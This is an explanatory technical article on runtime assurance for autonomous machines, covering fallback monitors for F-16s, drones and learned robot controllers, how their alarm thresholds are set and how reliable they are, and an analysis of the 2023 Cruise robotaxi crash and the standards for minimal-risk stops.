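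Even the backup need not be fully trusted if the monitor checks each of its plans. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), an unverified backup generates a sequence of commands, and the monitor checks whether they would keep the system safe permanently. If the backup later fails to produce a plan that passes, the machine can follow the last one that did. The researchers applied the method to simulated groups of F-16s, using a main controller and a backup that were both known to be flawed. Engineers must then verify the monitor and its model of the aircraft instead.

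### How far a ground robot must see

Consider a ground robot travelling at 10 m/s whose backup is to brake to a halt. It takes 0.5 seconds to react and then slows at 4 m/s². With v for speed, t for the delay and a for the braking rate, its stopping distance is

d = v × t + v² / (2a) = 5 + 12.5 = 17.5 m.

At this speed, a state is recoverable if the nearest obstacle is at least 17.5 metres ahead. Suppose the monitor checks ten times a second, so the robot moves 1 metre between checks. If an obstacle is 18.2 metres away, the robot could still stop in time. But by the next check it would be 17.2 metres away, so the monitor must start the backup now.

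The robot must also treat the space beyond its sensors' range as if it contained an obstacle, so it must slow down if it can't see at least 17.5 metres ahead. If it can see only 10 metres, it must stay below about 7.2 m/s.

Hobbs and colleagues use a similar example, a car approaching a wall, but without a reaction delay. If the robot's designers left out the half-second delay, they would calculate that the robot could stop from 11.8 m/s within 17.5 metres. It would actually need 23.4 metres.

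A wet floor might halve the braking rate to 2 m/s² and increase the stopping distance to 30 metres. A robot that still used the dry-floor distance would begin its stop 17.5 metres from the obstacle and hit it at about 7 m/s. If a person were walking towards the robot at 2 m/s on a dry floor, the robot would need another 6 metres, because it takes 3 seconds to stop.

For a mine-clearing robot moving at 0.5 m/s, the same formula gives less than 30 centimetres, so a detector 1 metre ahead of the tool leaves plenty of room to stop.

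### What can defeat the backup

A stored map may be too coarse, or it may be out of date and lack a mast built after the survey. The safety buffer allows for small errors. F-16 pilots can choose a normal buffer or, for very low flying, a smaller one that gives less protection but causes fewer false alarms.

Faulty sensors could make the backup dangerous. If the navigation system reported the wrong attitude, the aircraft might roll upside down and pull into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore checks that its components are responding and their data are plausible, and it does not activate if it detects a fault. This prevents a harmful manoeuvre but leaves the pilot without protection. Giving the problem back to a person can also be dangerous, as the crash of Air France 447 showed.

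The model of the machine can also be wrong, as with the robot on the wet floor. Designers can allow for this by predicting a range of possible paths and requiring all of them to be safe. A wider range makes the system intervene earlier, which makes false alarms more likely.

The backup system, Auto GCAS, is also rated only for certain conditions. Lift falls with the square of the speed, so at half the speed the wings can produce only a quarter as much, and a slow F-16 may be unable to pull 5g. Auto GCAS does not activate below a minimum speed or when the aircraft's nose is too high relative to the airflow. It alerts the pilot when the aircraft is too slow for the recovery.

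Avoiding one hazard may lead to another, such as when pulling up from the ground puts the jet on a collision course with another aircraft. Lockheed Martin and the US government have developed an integrated system that handles both dangers together. Hobbs and colleagues describe a cheaper alternative that keeps the safety systems separate and responds to the most urgent danger first. Each system is easier to verify, but the aircraft may enter forbidden airspace while avoiding the ground.

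Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) warn in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that safety guarantees may not hold outside the operational design domain, so a system also needs monitors that detect unfamiliar situations.

### Sharing control with a learned pilot

A sudden switch to a backup controller suits a rare emergency. But if the main controller often works close to a limit, the machine may keep switching between the two, which can wear out its moving parts. Auto GCAS avoids this by continuing its recovery until the aircraft is clear of the ground. Another solution is to blend the two controllers' commands.

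Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested blending on the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 modified for research. Their system, Guardrails, simulates a backup manoeuvre (usually a level turn away from the boundary) and calculates a safety margin h, which falls to zero at the edge of the recoverable states. The command sent to the aircraft is

(1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, where λ = e^(−βh).

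The constant β determines how close the aircraft gets to the limit before the backup has a noticeable effect. Far from the limit, λ is almost zero and the pilot has control. When βh is about 0.7, the pilot and the backup each have half the control, and when h reaches zero, the backup has all of it.

In September 2024 a pilot tried to break the limits in 14 test scenarios over five flights. Guardrails kept the aircraft between an artificial floor at 18,700 feet and a ceiling at 22,700 feet, and out of forbidden airspace. But the aircraft briefly exceeded its 4g limit by a fraction of a g, because its controls responded in a more complicated way than in the simplified model. Singletary and colleagues suggest a wider margin or a better model.

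When the pilot kept pushing against the altitude limits, the aircraft bobbed gently up and down. Giving the backup more control would reduce this but give the pilot less. Guardrails also intervened fairly far above the floor, whereas the designers of Auto GCAS took care to avoid early intervention.

The team counted all 14 scenarios as successes, but 14 successes in a row could still occur with a true failure rate of about 20%. The tests also used a human pilot in place of the learned controller that such a system might supervise. Deliberate attempts to break the limits are a demanding test, but a neural network could change its commands much faster than a person can move a stick, which might make a slight error in the model matter more.

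In February 2026 Lockheed Martin announced that an AI agent trained in simulation had flown missile-evasion manoeuvres on the same aircraft, the X-62A, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force's X-62A aircraft hosts Lockheed Martin's tactical AI* (2026). Evading a missile can require hard turns close to the aircraft's limits, so a filter that intervened too early could expose the aircraft to the missile.

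Developers can also use run-time assurance, often called a *shield* in this setting, while training a controller. The controller can then practise without causing a crash and learn to complete its task within the limits. But if the shield corrects every dangerous command, the controller may never learn to avoid giving such commands, and may come to depend on the shield in normal operation. Hobbs and colleagues caution that run-time assurance should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

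## Robots with learned controllers that watch for unfamiliar situations

The F-16's monitor works because engineers can calculate, from the jet's speed and dive angle, whether a pull-up will still clear the ground. Nobody can write such a formula for a robot that learned to fold cloth from human demonstrations. Its controller is a neural network that turns camera images into movements, and the situations it can handle depend on what the demonstrations included.

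Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, describe how a learned skill can fail when the task, the surroundings or the robot's body changes. A robot may recognise a new cup without having learned how to grip it, and a movement that works for one arm may be impossible for another.

### Why the controller gives no warning

A neural network is a calculation that produces an output for any image of the right size. If a controller trained on daylight images receives a dark one, it still outputs a movement just as quickly and in the same format. Training adjusts the network until its movements match the demonstrations, but it doesn't create a signal for images unlike those in the demonstrations.

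Errors also compound. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, counts this among the main obstacles to using such robots outside the laboratory. If an arm reaches a centimetre too far to the left, its camera may show a view that no demonstration contained, which makes the next movement less reliable too. The robot can therefore end up in an unfamiliar situation even though nothing around it has changed.

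A learned system can meet unfamiliar inputs inside its operational design domain as well as outside it. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign reader in a car built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the car's domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but may appear in too few training images. The network may also fail to learn a sign that was in the training images, because of how engineers set up the training. A check on which country the car is in would catch only the Chinese sign.

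### Three kinds of warning signal

One kind of monitor measures how far the present scene is from the training data. It uses an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a neural network computes so that similar scenes get similar lists. The developers store the embeddings of scenes in which the robot worked well. For a new scene with embedding e, a simple score is

s = −max over i of (eᵢ · e) / (|eᵢ| |e|),

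where the eᵢ are the stored embeddings. The fraction is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and lower when they differ. The score is therefore −1 if the robot has met an identical scene before, and it rises as the closest match gets worse.

Another signal is disagreement between the robot's successive plans. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) use it in a monitor named Sentinel, described in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*. Suppose a controller plans 16 movements, carries out 8 and then plans again. The last 8 movements of the old plan cover the same moments as the first 8 of the new one. If the old plan passes an obstacle on the left and the new one passes it on the right, the robot may hit the obstacle.

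Two good plans can also differ by chance, because these controllers choose partly at random. Sentinel therefore generates a batch of plans each time and compares it statistically with the previous one. It adds up the differences over the run, so small differences that persist eventually raise the alarm.

Comparing plans cannot detect when a robot consistently puts an object in the wrong place, so Sentinel also uses a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and outputs text. The model receives a video of the run so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit, and assesses whether the robot is making progress. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond, which is fast enough for a stalled robot but too slow to prevent an imminent collision.

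### Setting the alarm from successful runs

The alarm is raised when the score passes a threshold. Developers often set this threshold using only successful runs, because failed runs are scarce and can be expensive to collect.

Suppose engineers record 99 successful runs, give each a single score and rank them from lowest to highest. They set the threshold at the 95th score. A new successful run under the same conditions is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions in the ranking, so it has a 5% chance of landing above the threshold and causing a false alarm. This method, *conformal prediction*, works for any network and any distribution of scores.

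The number of runs used to set the threshold limits how low a false-alarm rate can be guaranteed. The highest threshold that n runs can support is the highest score among them, and a new successful run has a 1 in n + 1 chance of exceeding it. Guaranteeing a rate of 5% therefore requires at least 19 runs. Agia and colleagues used 50 in simulation but only 10 for their real robot, so the lowest rate they could guarantee for the robot was about 9%.

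The guarantee also has to cover the whole run. If developers set a separate 5% threshold for each moment, a successful run has many chances to cross one and raise a false alarm. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, compared the two approaches by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs that raise no alarm. In one simulated test, thresholds fitted to whole runs scored 74%, and thresholds fitted moment by moment scored 62%. They also note that if two monitors each have a 5% limit and either can raise the alarm, the combined limit is 10%.

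None of this limits how often the monitor misses a failure. Successful runs show how high the score gets when nothing goes wrong, but a failed run could still score lower than all of them. Agia and colleagues say that a guarantee on detecting failures would also require data from failed runs. That guarantee would cover only failures like the ones collected.

A monitor can also exceed its limit on false alarms in new conditions. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) tested a monitor that compared camera images from a driving simulator with stored images. It gave false alarms on 5% of normal scenes, but this rose to 57% when the stored images came only from other routes, even though the new routes were no more dangerous and looked only slightly different.

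### Keeping several fallbacks within reach

An alarm alone does not tell the robot which fallback to use. Sinha and colleagues' system, AESOP, combines a fast check for anomalies with a slower language model that chooses the response. Their main example is a simulated drone delivering a package, with a car park and a field marked in advance as emergency landing areas. AESOP works as follows:

1. Several times a second, it compares a text description of the scene with the stored ones.
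2. While the scene looks normal, the drone flies towards its target, but only in ways that keep at least one fallback within reach.
3. If the scene looks unusual, AESOP sends the description to the language model. Until the answer arrives, the drone makes only movements that keep all the currently available fallbacks within reach.
4. The drone then resumes its delivery or flies to the landing area that the model chose.

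Step 3 extends the recoverability rule behind Auto GCAS to several backups and a known delay. A drone may be able to reach both the car park and the field now, but overshoot one of them if it flies on for 1.5 seconds. AESOP therefore plans a route to each area and keeps the routes identical for the first 1.5 seconds. In the simulation, the drone slowed and descended along the shared part.

Sinha and colleagues prove that if a fallback is within reach at the start, at least one will always remain within reach, and that the drone will reach the area the model chooses. The proof assumes that the drone moves as predicted and that the model answers within the time limit. They compared AESOP with two simpler planners in 500 simulated scenarios.

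| Planner | How it prepares | Reached the chosen area |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Plans a recovery only after detecting a danger | 15% |
| Earlier fallback planner | Plans fallbacks ahead but ignores the monitor's delay | 23% |
| AESOP | Keeps the fallbacks within reach during the delay | 100% |

The middle row shows that planning fallbacks in advance helped only slightly when the planner did not account for the time needed to decide.

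The 100% success rate measures only how well the drone flew, because a run counted as a success even if the language model had chosen badly. The researchers tested the judgement of language models separately, using written descriptions of anomalies that an air taxi might meet. GPT-4, reasoning step by step, called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the harmless ones. GPT-3.5 did worse, at 82% and 28%. Newer models would probably do better than either.

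The delay may be a harder problem. The simulation allowed 1.5 seconds for an answer. When the researchers sent questions from the computer used on their real drone, GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds on average and GPT-4 took 18.9. At its average speed of 2.5 metres per second, the simulated drone would cover about 4 metres in 1.5 seconds and 47 metres in 18.9. A designer can allow more time, but the drone must then fly more cautiously even when nothing is wrong, because it must always be ready for a delay of that length.

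Sinha and colleagues leave open what the drone should do if the answer comes too late. Hovering would be a reasonable default for many drones.

The fast check takes about 0.05 seconds on the drone's own computer, including the time to identify the objects in view. It uses a small language model with 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). In tests on scenes described in text, such checks detected anomalies better than GPT-4 once the stored descriptions covered enough kinds of object, and this variety mattered more than the number of recordings.

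The researchers also flew a real drone over a floor scattered with objects such as a bicycle tyre and a football. It was meant to land on a red box. When another drone was already there, it landed on a blue box instead, and when both boxes were occupied it went to a holding zone and hovered. A keyboard that was not in the stored scenes set off the fast check, but the language model classified it as harmless and the drone landed normally. These flights show that the parts work together, but they are too few to estimate an error rate.

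### Creating fallbacks during operation

AESOP can use only landing areas that people have marked for it, so it is of limited help over unsurveyed districts. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes FORTRESS, a system that finds its own landing areas. People give it only general descriptions of a fallback, such as "empty flat roofs".

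FORTRESS runs its slow steps while the robot is operating normally. A vision-language model marks places in the camera image that fit the description, and the software converts them into map positions. This takes about 6 seconds. Another model lists what could go wrong in these surroundings, such as "near human" or "high temperature", which takes 4 to 16 seconds depending on the model.

FORTRESS then uses embeddings to set a threshold for each danger on the list. It measures how similar descriptions of known safe scenes are to a danger such as "near human", and the robot avoids any place that is significantly more similar. A four-legged robot could therefore treat a ladder as safe and a person standing on one as a hazard, without having experienced an accident.

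After an alarm, FORTRESS runs only its quick steps. It checks descriptions for danger in about 0.01 seconds and plans a route around the dangerous places in 1.3 seconds on average. If it finds no safe route to one roof, it tries another. In a simulated city, it produced safe plans more often than a planner based on AESOP, which did not avoid dangerous places on the way to its fallback.

The accuracy of the danger check depended heavily on the embedding model. On data from the four-legged robot in a room under construction, balanced accuracy was 90% with one model but 73% and 66% with two others. The best model for that robot was not the best for simulated boats or road vehicles. A developer would need examples of dangerous scenes to choose a model, and those are scarce. Asking a reasoning model directly about each scene reached 87%, so the main advantage of FORTRESS on this robot was speed.

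FORTRESS also lacks some of AESOP's protection. It starts planning its route after the alarm, and its safety proof covers a route it has found but does not guarantee that one exists. People may also have walked onto a roof since the model marked it as empty. Ganai and colleagues acknowledge that the system treats dangerous areas as fixed circles and does not account for wind or moving obstacles. A designer could combine the two systems, using FORTRESS to find landing places and AESOP to keep them within reach.

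### Unfamiliar but harmless, familiar but dangerous

The keyboard was unfamiliar but harmless, and a robot that stopped for every such object would get little done. Agia and colleagues measured the problem in a simulation where two robot arms close a box. The controller succeeded in 91% of runs with boxes like those in its training, and in 41% when the researchers changed the boxes' size and proportions. A good monitor should not interrupt the runs that succeed with unfamiliar boxes.

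| Monitor, with unfamiliar boxes | Failures caught | Successes left alone | Average time to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, using the controller's own image features | 100% | 0% | 1.6 s |
| Distance, using general image features (CLIP) | 100% | 0% | 8.2 s |
| Sentinel's comparison of plans | 99% | 93% | 14.7 s |
| Vision-language model with video | 69% | 95% | 21.0 s |
| Sentinel, both signals | 100% | 90% | 14.3 s |

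The distance monitors raised an alarm in every run with an unfamiliar box, whether or not the robot closed it. Their perfect detection rate and early alarms are therefore not useful here, because an operator could get the same result by banning unfamiliar boxes.

The controller also failed in 9% of runs under familiar conditions, with ordinary boxes. The distance monitor that used the controller's own features caught only a quarter of those failures. Two distance monitors that used general image features caught all of them, but only after about 16 and 18 seconds, whereas comparing plans detected failures after 7 seconds. By then, the failure itself had probably made the scene look unusual to the image-based monitors.

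Many researchers conclude that a monitor should predict failure rather than detect novelty. The box results support this when a robot has a clear task and the main worry is that it will do the task badly. But a drone can carry out its task perfectly and still land on a burning roof. Its plans would be consistent and its progress good, so Sentinel's two signals might not reveal the danger, while a check for unusual scenes might detect the fire.

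The consequences of a false alarm also matter, as they did for the robot deciding whether to stop at a mine. In AESOP, a novelty alarm only slows the drone while the language model answers. That delay is acceptable if a keyboard occasionally sets off the alarm, but not if more than half of all normal scenes do, as happened on the unfamiliar driving routes.

### Newer monitors that predict failure

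The Sentinel monitor detected more than 97% of failures across simulated and real tasks. The controllers were *diffusion policies*, which start from random numbers and refine them step by step into a series of movements. Agia and colleagues call the failures "unknown" because they set the monitor's threshold using only successful runs. They created unfamiliar conditions by changing the size, shape or position of objects, so the 97% figure does not cover a broken camera or a person walking into the scene.

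Using two signals helped most when the robot failed without behaving erratically. In those tests, comparing plans caught only 44% of failures, while using both signals caught 93% but raised the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points. Sentinel aims to detect failures as they happen rather than predict them, so it may detect them too late to prevent a spill or a collision.

*RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor from Siemens and Worcester Polytechnic Institute that was part of a system that acted on its alarms. The researchers first trained it to predict what the cameras would show after a given series of commands, using 25 hours of recordings from 12 tasks without marking which runs had failed. They then used a much smaller set of labelled runs to teach it to recognise the current stage of a task, a failure and the end of the task. In operation it needs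 only the instruction and the camera images, so it can monitor a robot without access to the controller.

In the real-world test, one robot arm picked up a reel and handed it to another, which placed it in a box. There were 18 failures in 40 trials. RoboMonitor detected 15, and the robot recovered from 13 of those using routines engineers had written in advance. The robot completed 35 trials, and the monitor never triggered a recovery by mistake. Without recovery, the robot would have completed only 22 trials, assuming each failure occurred in a separate trial and would have ended it.

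These results are for a task that RoboMonitor had trained on, so they do not show how it would perform on an unfamiliar one. Labelled examples mattered more for detecting failures than for recognising stages. With 52 labelled runs, RoboMonitor was worse at detecting failures than a competing monitor trained on the same runs, but with 100 it was better.

ReAP, by Liu and colleagues, is designed to raise an alarm before the robot makes a bad movement. One part scores the risk in the current camera image. The other uses the image and the controller's proposed movements to predict a compressed description of the resulting scene, then scores its risk in the same way. The monitor raises the alarm if either score is too high.

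The researchers trained ReAP on runs labeled only as successes or failures. They assigned a risk of 0 to every moment of a successful run, and a risk that rose steadily from 0 to 1 over the course of a failed run. This is crude, since a robot may do everything right until it drops a cup at the end, but it means people don't have to mark when each failure began.

The researchers checked that the predictions depended on the proposed movements by replacing them with movements from another run of the same task. Balanced accuracy fell from 76% to 67%. The predictor and the image check also each caught failures that the other missed. In one set of 75 failed simulated runs, both caught 41, the predictor alone caught 17, the image check alone caught 4, and neither caught 13. Together they raised false alarms in 21 of 75 successful runs, or 28%. Each had a nominal false-alarm limit of 15%, so the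 combined rate was close to the 30% that two such limits allow.

On a real robot, ReAP reached a balanced accuracy of 71% for folding cloth, 80% for picking up cubes and 90% for stacking plates, with 40 runs per task. Liu and colleagues recorded the alarms but let the robot carry on, which let them compare several monitors on identical runs. They did not test whether the robot could have used the warnings to recover.

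### What a few dozen trials can show

Testing real robots is slow, and researchers often have to reset the scene by hand after each run, so the results come from few runs. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals, as in the mine-clearing tests.

| Monitor and real task | Result | Range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel, pushing a chair | Caught 10 of 10 failures | 69–100% |
| Sentinel, pushing a chair | False alarm in 1 of 10 successes | 0.3–45% |
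| RoboMonitor, packing reels | Caught 15 of 18 failures | 59–96% |
| RoboMonitor, packing reels | Recovered from 13 of 18 failures | 47–90% |
| RoboMonitor, packing reels | No mistaken recovery in 40 trials | 0–9% |

These trials can show that a monitor works on a physical robot, and they would probably reveal a useless one, but they cannot distinguish between monitors of similar quality. In the chair test, for example, Sentinel's comparison of plans caught 8 failures and its vision-language model caught 9. To show that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of failures, researchers would need to test it on about 370 failures without a miss.

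More runs would narrow these ranges, but only for the same robot, task and kinds of failure. Liu and colleagues tested Sentinel's comparison of plans, without its vision-language model, on a different controller doing simulated household tasks. It caught about 94% of failures, but its balanced accuracy was 58%, which implies false alarms in nearly 80% of successful runs. They were promoting a rival monitor and may not have tuned Sentinel's as well as its makers would have. Even so, the false-alarm rate is high enough that an operator would need to retest a monitor after changing the controller.

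ReAP also performed poorly on new tasks. When the researchers trained it on seven tasks and tested it on three others, its balanced accuracy was 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. They had even set its alarm thresholds using successful runs of the new tasks, which a robot would not have in an unexpected situation.

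## The Cruise crash of 2023, where the fallback did the harm

A monitor can raise an alarm correctly and still trigger the wrong fallback. On 2 October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco. The car detected the collision and stopped. It then pulled over, as it was designed to do after many types of collision, and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 metres).

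Cruise (2024) published two reviews it had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a partly redacted one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged their timelines and drew safety lessons that neither firm had been asked for. He advises readers to assume that both reviews present Cruise as favourably as possible. If so, their criticisms of the car are more credible.

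### From the first impact to the last stop

The Cruise car, which had no passengers, was in the lane nearer the kerb, beside a Nissan with a human driver. As the two cars set off from a red light, a pedestrian was crossing the road ahead against the signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. Times below are measured from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

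| Time | Event | Speed of the Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 s | The pedestrian steps onto the crossing | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 s | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 s | The software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 s | The front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
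| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her | Slowing |
| 1.78 s | The car stops | 0 mph |
| 1.83 s | The car starts to pull over | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 s | Wheel sensors trigger a fault response | Slowing |
| 8.8 s | The car stops for good | 0 mph |

The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 38 seconds before the impact. The software predicted paths for her and for the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it checked those paths only for conflicts with the car's own route and did not account for what might happen if the two collided. About two seconds before the impact it lost track of her, and afterwards it recognised her only intermittently. The car finally braked because the software detected "occupied space" ahead.

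Exponent concluded that the car might have hit her even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's collision. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own figures. A braking command 0.78 seconds before the car hit her would have prevented it from touching her, and the Nissan had hit her more than two seconds before that point. Exponent's case is stronger for human drivers, who typically take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night.

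### Why the car moved again

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) explains that the company's software chose its response to each collision based on the other road users involved, the place of impact and the apparent severity. For this purpose, the software treated everything except motor vehicles and other large objects as a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or a cyclist, even if it could not identify the object. Losing track of what the object was therefore made no difference to the response, because the software was already treating the object as a person.

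The software misjudged where the car had hit her. To locate an impact, it used the positions of the objects it had been tracking just beforehand. The pedestrian was so low and close that the lidar could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software recorded a side impact, which led to an "outermost lane stop" that moves the car out of the way of traffic. A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop.

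The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the position and looked for another. With a correct map, the car would presumably have stayed where it was, even after the mistake about the impact.

Correcting either error might have prevented the pedestrian's second injury, but a design that needs both the map and the impact location to be right is fragile. Koopman regards map errors as inevitable. The more basic fault was that classifying the collision as a "side impact" was enough to make the car pull over, though that label only describes where contact began. Pulling over is safe only if nobody is under or against the car after the collision, and the published reviews describe no step that checked this.

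The car had recorded a good deal of relevant evidence by the time it first stopped:

| Question | Evidence at the first stop | Result in the software |
|---|---|---|
| Had the car hit a person? | A pedestrian tracked for about 36 seconds, then an object in the same area | Treated the object as a vulnerable road user |
| Where was the impact? | A lidar view of one raised leg | Side impact, which was wrong |
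| Was anyone under the car? | Feet and lower legs in the left side camera; an anti-lock braking event as the wheel ran over her | Never tracked her there |
| Was the car already in a suitable place? | A position in the outermost lane, but a faulty map | Unsuitable, which was wrong |

While the pedestrian was under the car, the software briefly detected her legs but never classified them. As the car dragged her, her body resisted its movement. One wheel began to spin, and the left rear wheel's rotation no longer matched that of the others. The software treated the mismatch as a vehicle fault and stopped the car. Without the mismatch, according to Quinn Emanuel, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet while searching for a place to pull over.

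Cruise graded such faults on a scale of five "degraded states". In the mildest, the car could finish its shift. In the third it had to pull over, in the fourth it slowed gradually while steering away from dangerous places such as junctions, and in the fifth it stopped quickly in its lane. The states were defined by how well the car could still drive, so none of them covered a car that could drive well but had someone underneath it.

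A person could have supplied the missing judgement. Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact. According to notes from an internal interview, one staff member saw the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet and heard bumps, and another saw that the car "was already pulling over". The car had waited only about a twentieth of a second before moving.

Koopman recommends a brief wait for remote assistance after any detected collision. A wait alone might not have been enough, because Cruise first classed the crash as minor based on information from the same remote team. But it would at least have given someone the chance to look and keep the car stopped.

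### The recall and its aftermath

Cruise recalled the collision-detection software in all 950 of its driverless systems. According to the filing, a car that had hit a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path might pull over when it should stay still. Cruise had developed an update that would have kept the car still on 2 October. It installed the update in its test cars with human supervisors and promised to install it in the driverless fleet before those cars returned to the road.

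Cruise does not explain in the filing how the new software detects such a case. At a minimum, the update had to keep the car still in the circumstances of 2 October, and it could have done that by locating the impact correctly, without adding a check for people under the car. Cruise also left the space for the cause blank, as Waymo and Zoox later did in their recalls.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven just over 5 million miles when the crash happened. At the estimated rates, the chance of at least one such collision in that distance was 5% to 39%, so the crash fits the higher rate better, although a single event is weak evidence. Cruise's chief executive called the crash an "edge case". For a fleet that had driven 170 million miles, as Waymo's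 now has, the same estimate would imply 2 to 17 such collisions.

California's vehicle regulator suspended Cruise's permit for driverless testing on 24 October, mainly because the pull-over had increased the risk of further injury and Cruise had not disclosed it at a meeting the day after the crash (California DMV, 2023). NHTSA later announced a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports. Cruise also agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). The chief executive resigned, and the company laid off 24% of its employees (Axios, *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*, 2024).

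### Stopping at once, stopping in lane or leaving the road

Every driverless car needs a rule for choosing where to stop. ISO 23793-1, *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), divides minimal risk manoeuvres into stops in a traffic lane and on the road shoulder. It sets detailed requirements for the two simplest types, the *straight stop* and the *in-lane stop*.

| Manoeuvre | When it suits | Main danger |
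|---|---|---|
| Straight stop: the car brakes without following the lane | The car can no longer steer reliably or detect the lane | It may leave its lane on a bend |
| In-lane stop: the car steers along its lane while braking | The car can follow its lane but cannot safely leave it | Another vehicle may hit it, or it may block an ambulance |
| Shoulder stop: the car leaves the traffic lane | The car can still sense, steer and accelerate | It has to travel further, past or over anything it has failed to detect |

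ISO defines the purpose of a minimal risk manoeuvre as stopping in the safest achievable way rather than as quickly as possible, and leaves sudden braking to a separate collision-avoidance function that runs alongside it. The manoeuvre may break traffic rules if that reduces the risk, and the car may switch from one type of manoeuvre to another partway through. Once the manoeuvre has begun, the driving system cannot return to normal operation by itself.

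The standard is less useful for a case like Cruise's. Its examples of triggers do not include a collision, and Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. ISO also does not specify how a system should decide to begin a manoeuvre, because the industry has not agreed on how to classify the many possible causes.

The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) gives parking outside the traffic lanes as the preferred outcome for a car that cannot finish its trip. It allows a stop in the car's path if, for example, an axle breaks, the sensors contradict each other or a flood blocks the road. The only crashes it discusses are those in which damage prevents the car from moving. The preference is reasonable, but the Cruise car could move, so a rule of parking whenever possible would also have wrongly sent it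 towards the kerb.

Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021) argue in *Minimal risk condition for safety assurance of automated driving systems* that one minimal risk condition is not enough. A car's abilities can degrade in many ways, so they propose hierarchies of conditions. For example, a car that has lost one of several cameras might still reach a car park, while one that has lost its steering can only brake.

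Cruise's five degraded states already formed a hierarchy of this kind. It worked as designed for the wheel fault but could not have prevented the dragging, because the car's abilities had not degraded when the pull-over began. A hierarchy also has to rank the dangers around the car, including those the car would create by moving.

In an article for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, Bryant Walker Smith recalls proposing a ranking of the places where a car could stop, from wherever it happens to be, through a traffic lane, a narrow shoulder and a wide shoulder, to a car park or even the entrance of a hospital emergency department. He would also require a car to stop at least outside the traffic lanes, unless the rest of the vehicle or its surroundings prevent this.

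If only location matters, the Cruise car was moving to improve its position. Smith's minimum gives the right answer only if a person under the car counts as part of the surroundings. That is a reasonable reading, but a designer thinking of blizzards and blocked roads might not include that person.

Smith's distinction between the attainable and the expected condition addresses one ambiguity in "minimal risk". The Cruise crash shows that it is also unclear which risk the car should minimise, and for whom. The usual definition refers to the risk of a crash, which a car may well reduce by moving out of a live lane, even if the move injures someone who has already been hit. *Minimal risk condition* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, refers instead to the risk of "a collision or other loss", which would cover the dragging.

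Koopman objects to the word "minimal" itself, because the definition does not require the risk to be the lowest available.

### When staying put is the greater danger

Cruise had good reasons for wanting its cars out of the road. Smart Cities Dive reported that complaints about stranded vehicles began almost as soon as the company's San Francisco service did in 2022, and that critics also accused the cars of interfering with emergency vehicles. According to Audacy's *Driverless taxi test shut down in Calif*, one was in the way of crews heading to a mass shooting. The obstruction is far worse when many cars in a fleet freeze at once. Koopman suggests that the complaints and criticism may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars pull over so readily, though he offers no direct evidence.

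Even a manoeuvre that looks cautious can cause a crash. In August 2024, Cruise recalled 1,194 driving systems because they might brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind, according to *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024).

The balance depends heavily on the road. As an invented example, suppose a car has hit something and there is a 1% chance that moving would severely injure a person trapped underneath, while each minute of standing in a city street carries a 0.01% chance of an equally severe injury to someone else. Emergency crews reached the Cruise car in about eight minutes. Standing still for that long would carry a 0.08% risk, far less than the 1% risk from moving.

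On an unlit motorway, the risk from standing still might be 1 in 500 per minute, or 1.6% over eight minutes. If the only choices were to move immediately or to wait for the emergency crews, moving would be safer. But a 10-second wait for a remote employee to check the cameras would add only about 0.03%. If the employee could confirm that nobody was trapped, the car could then leave the lane.

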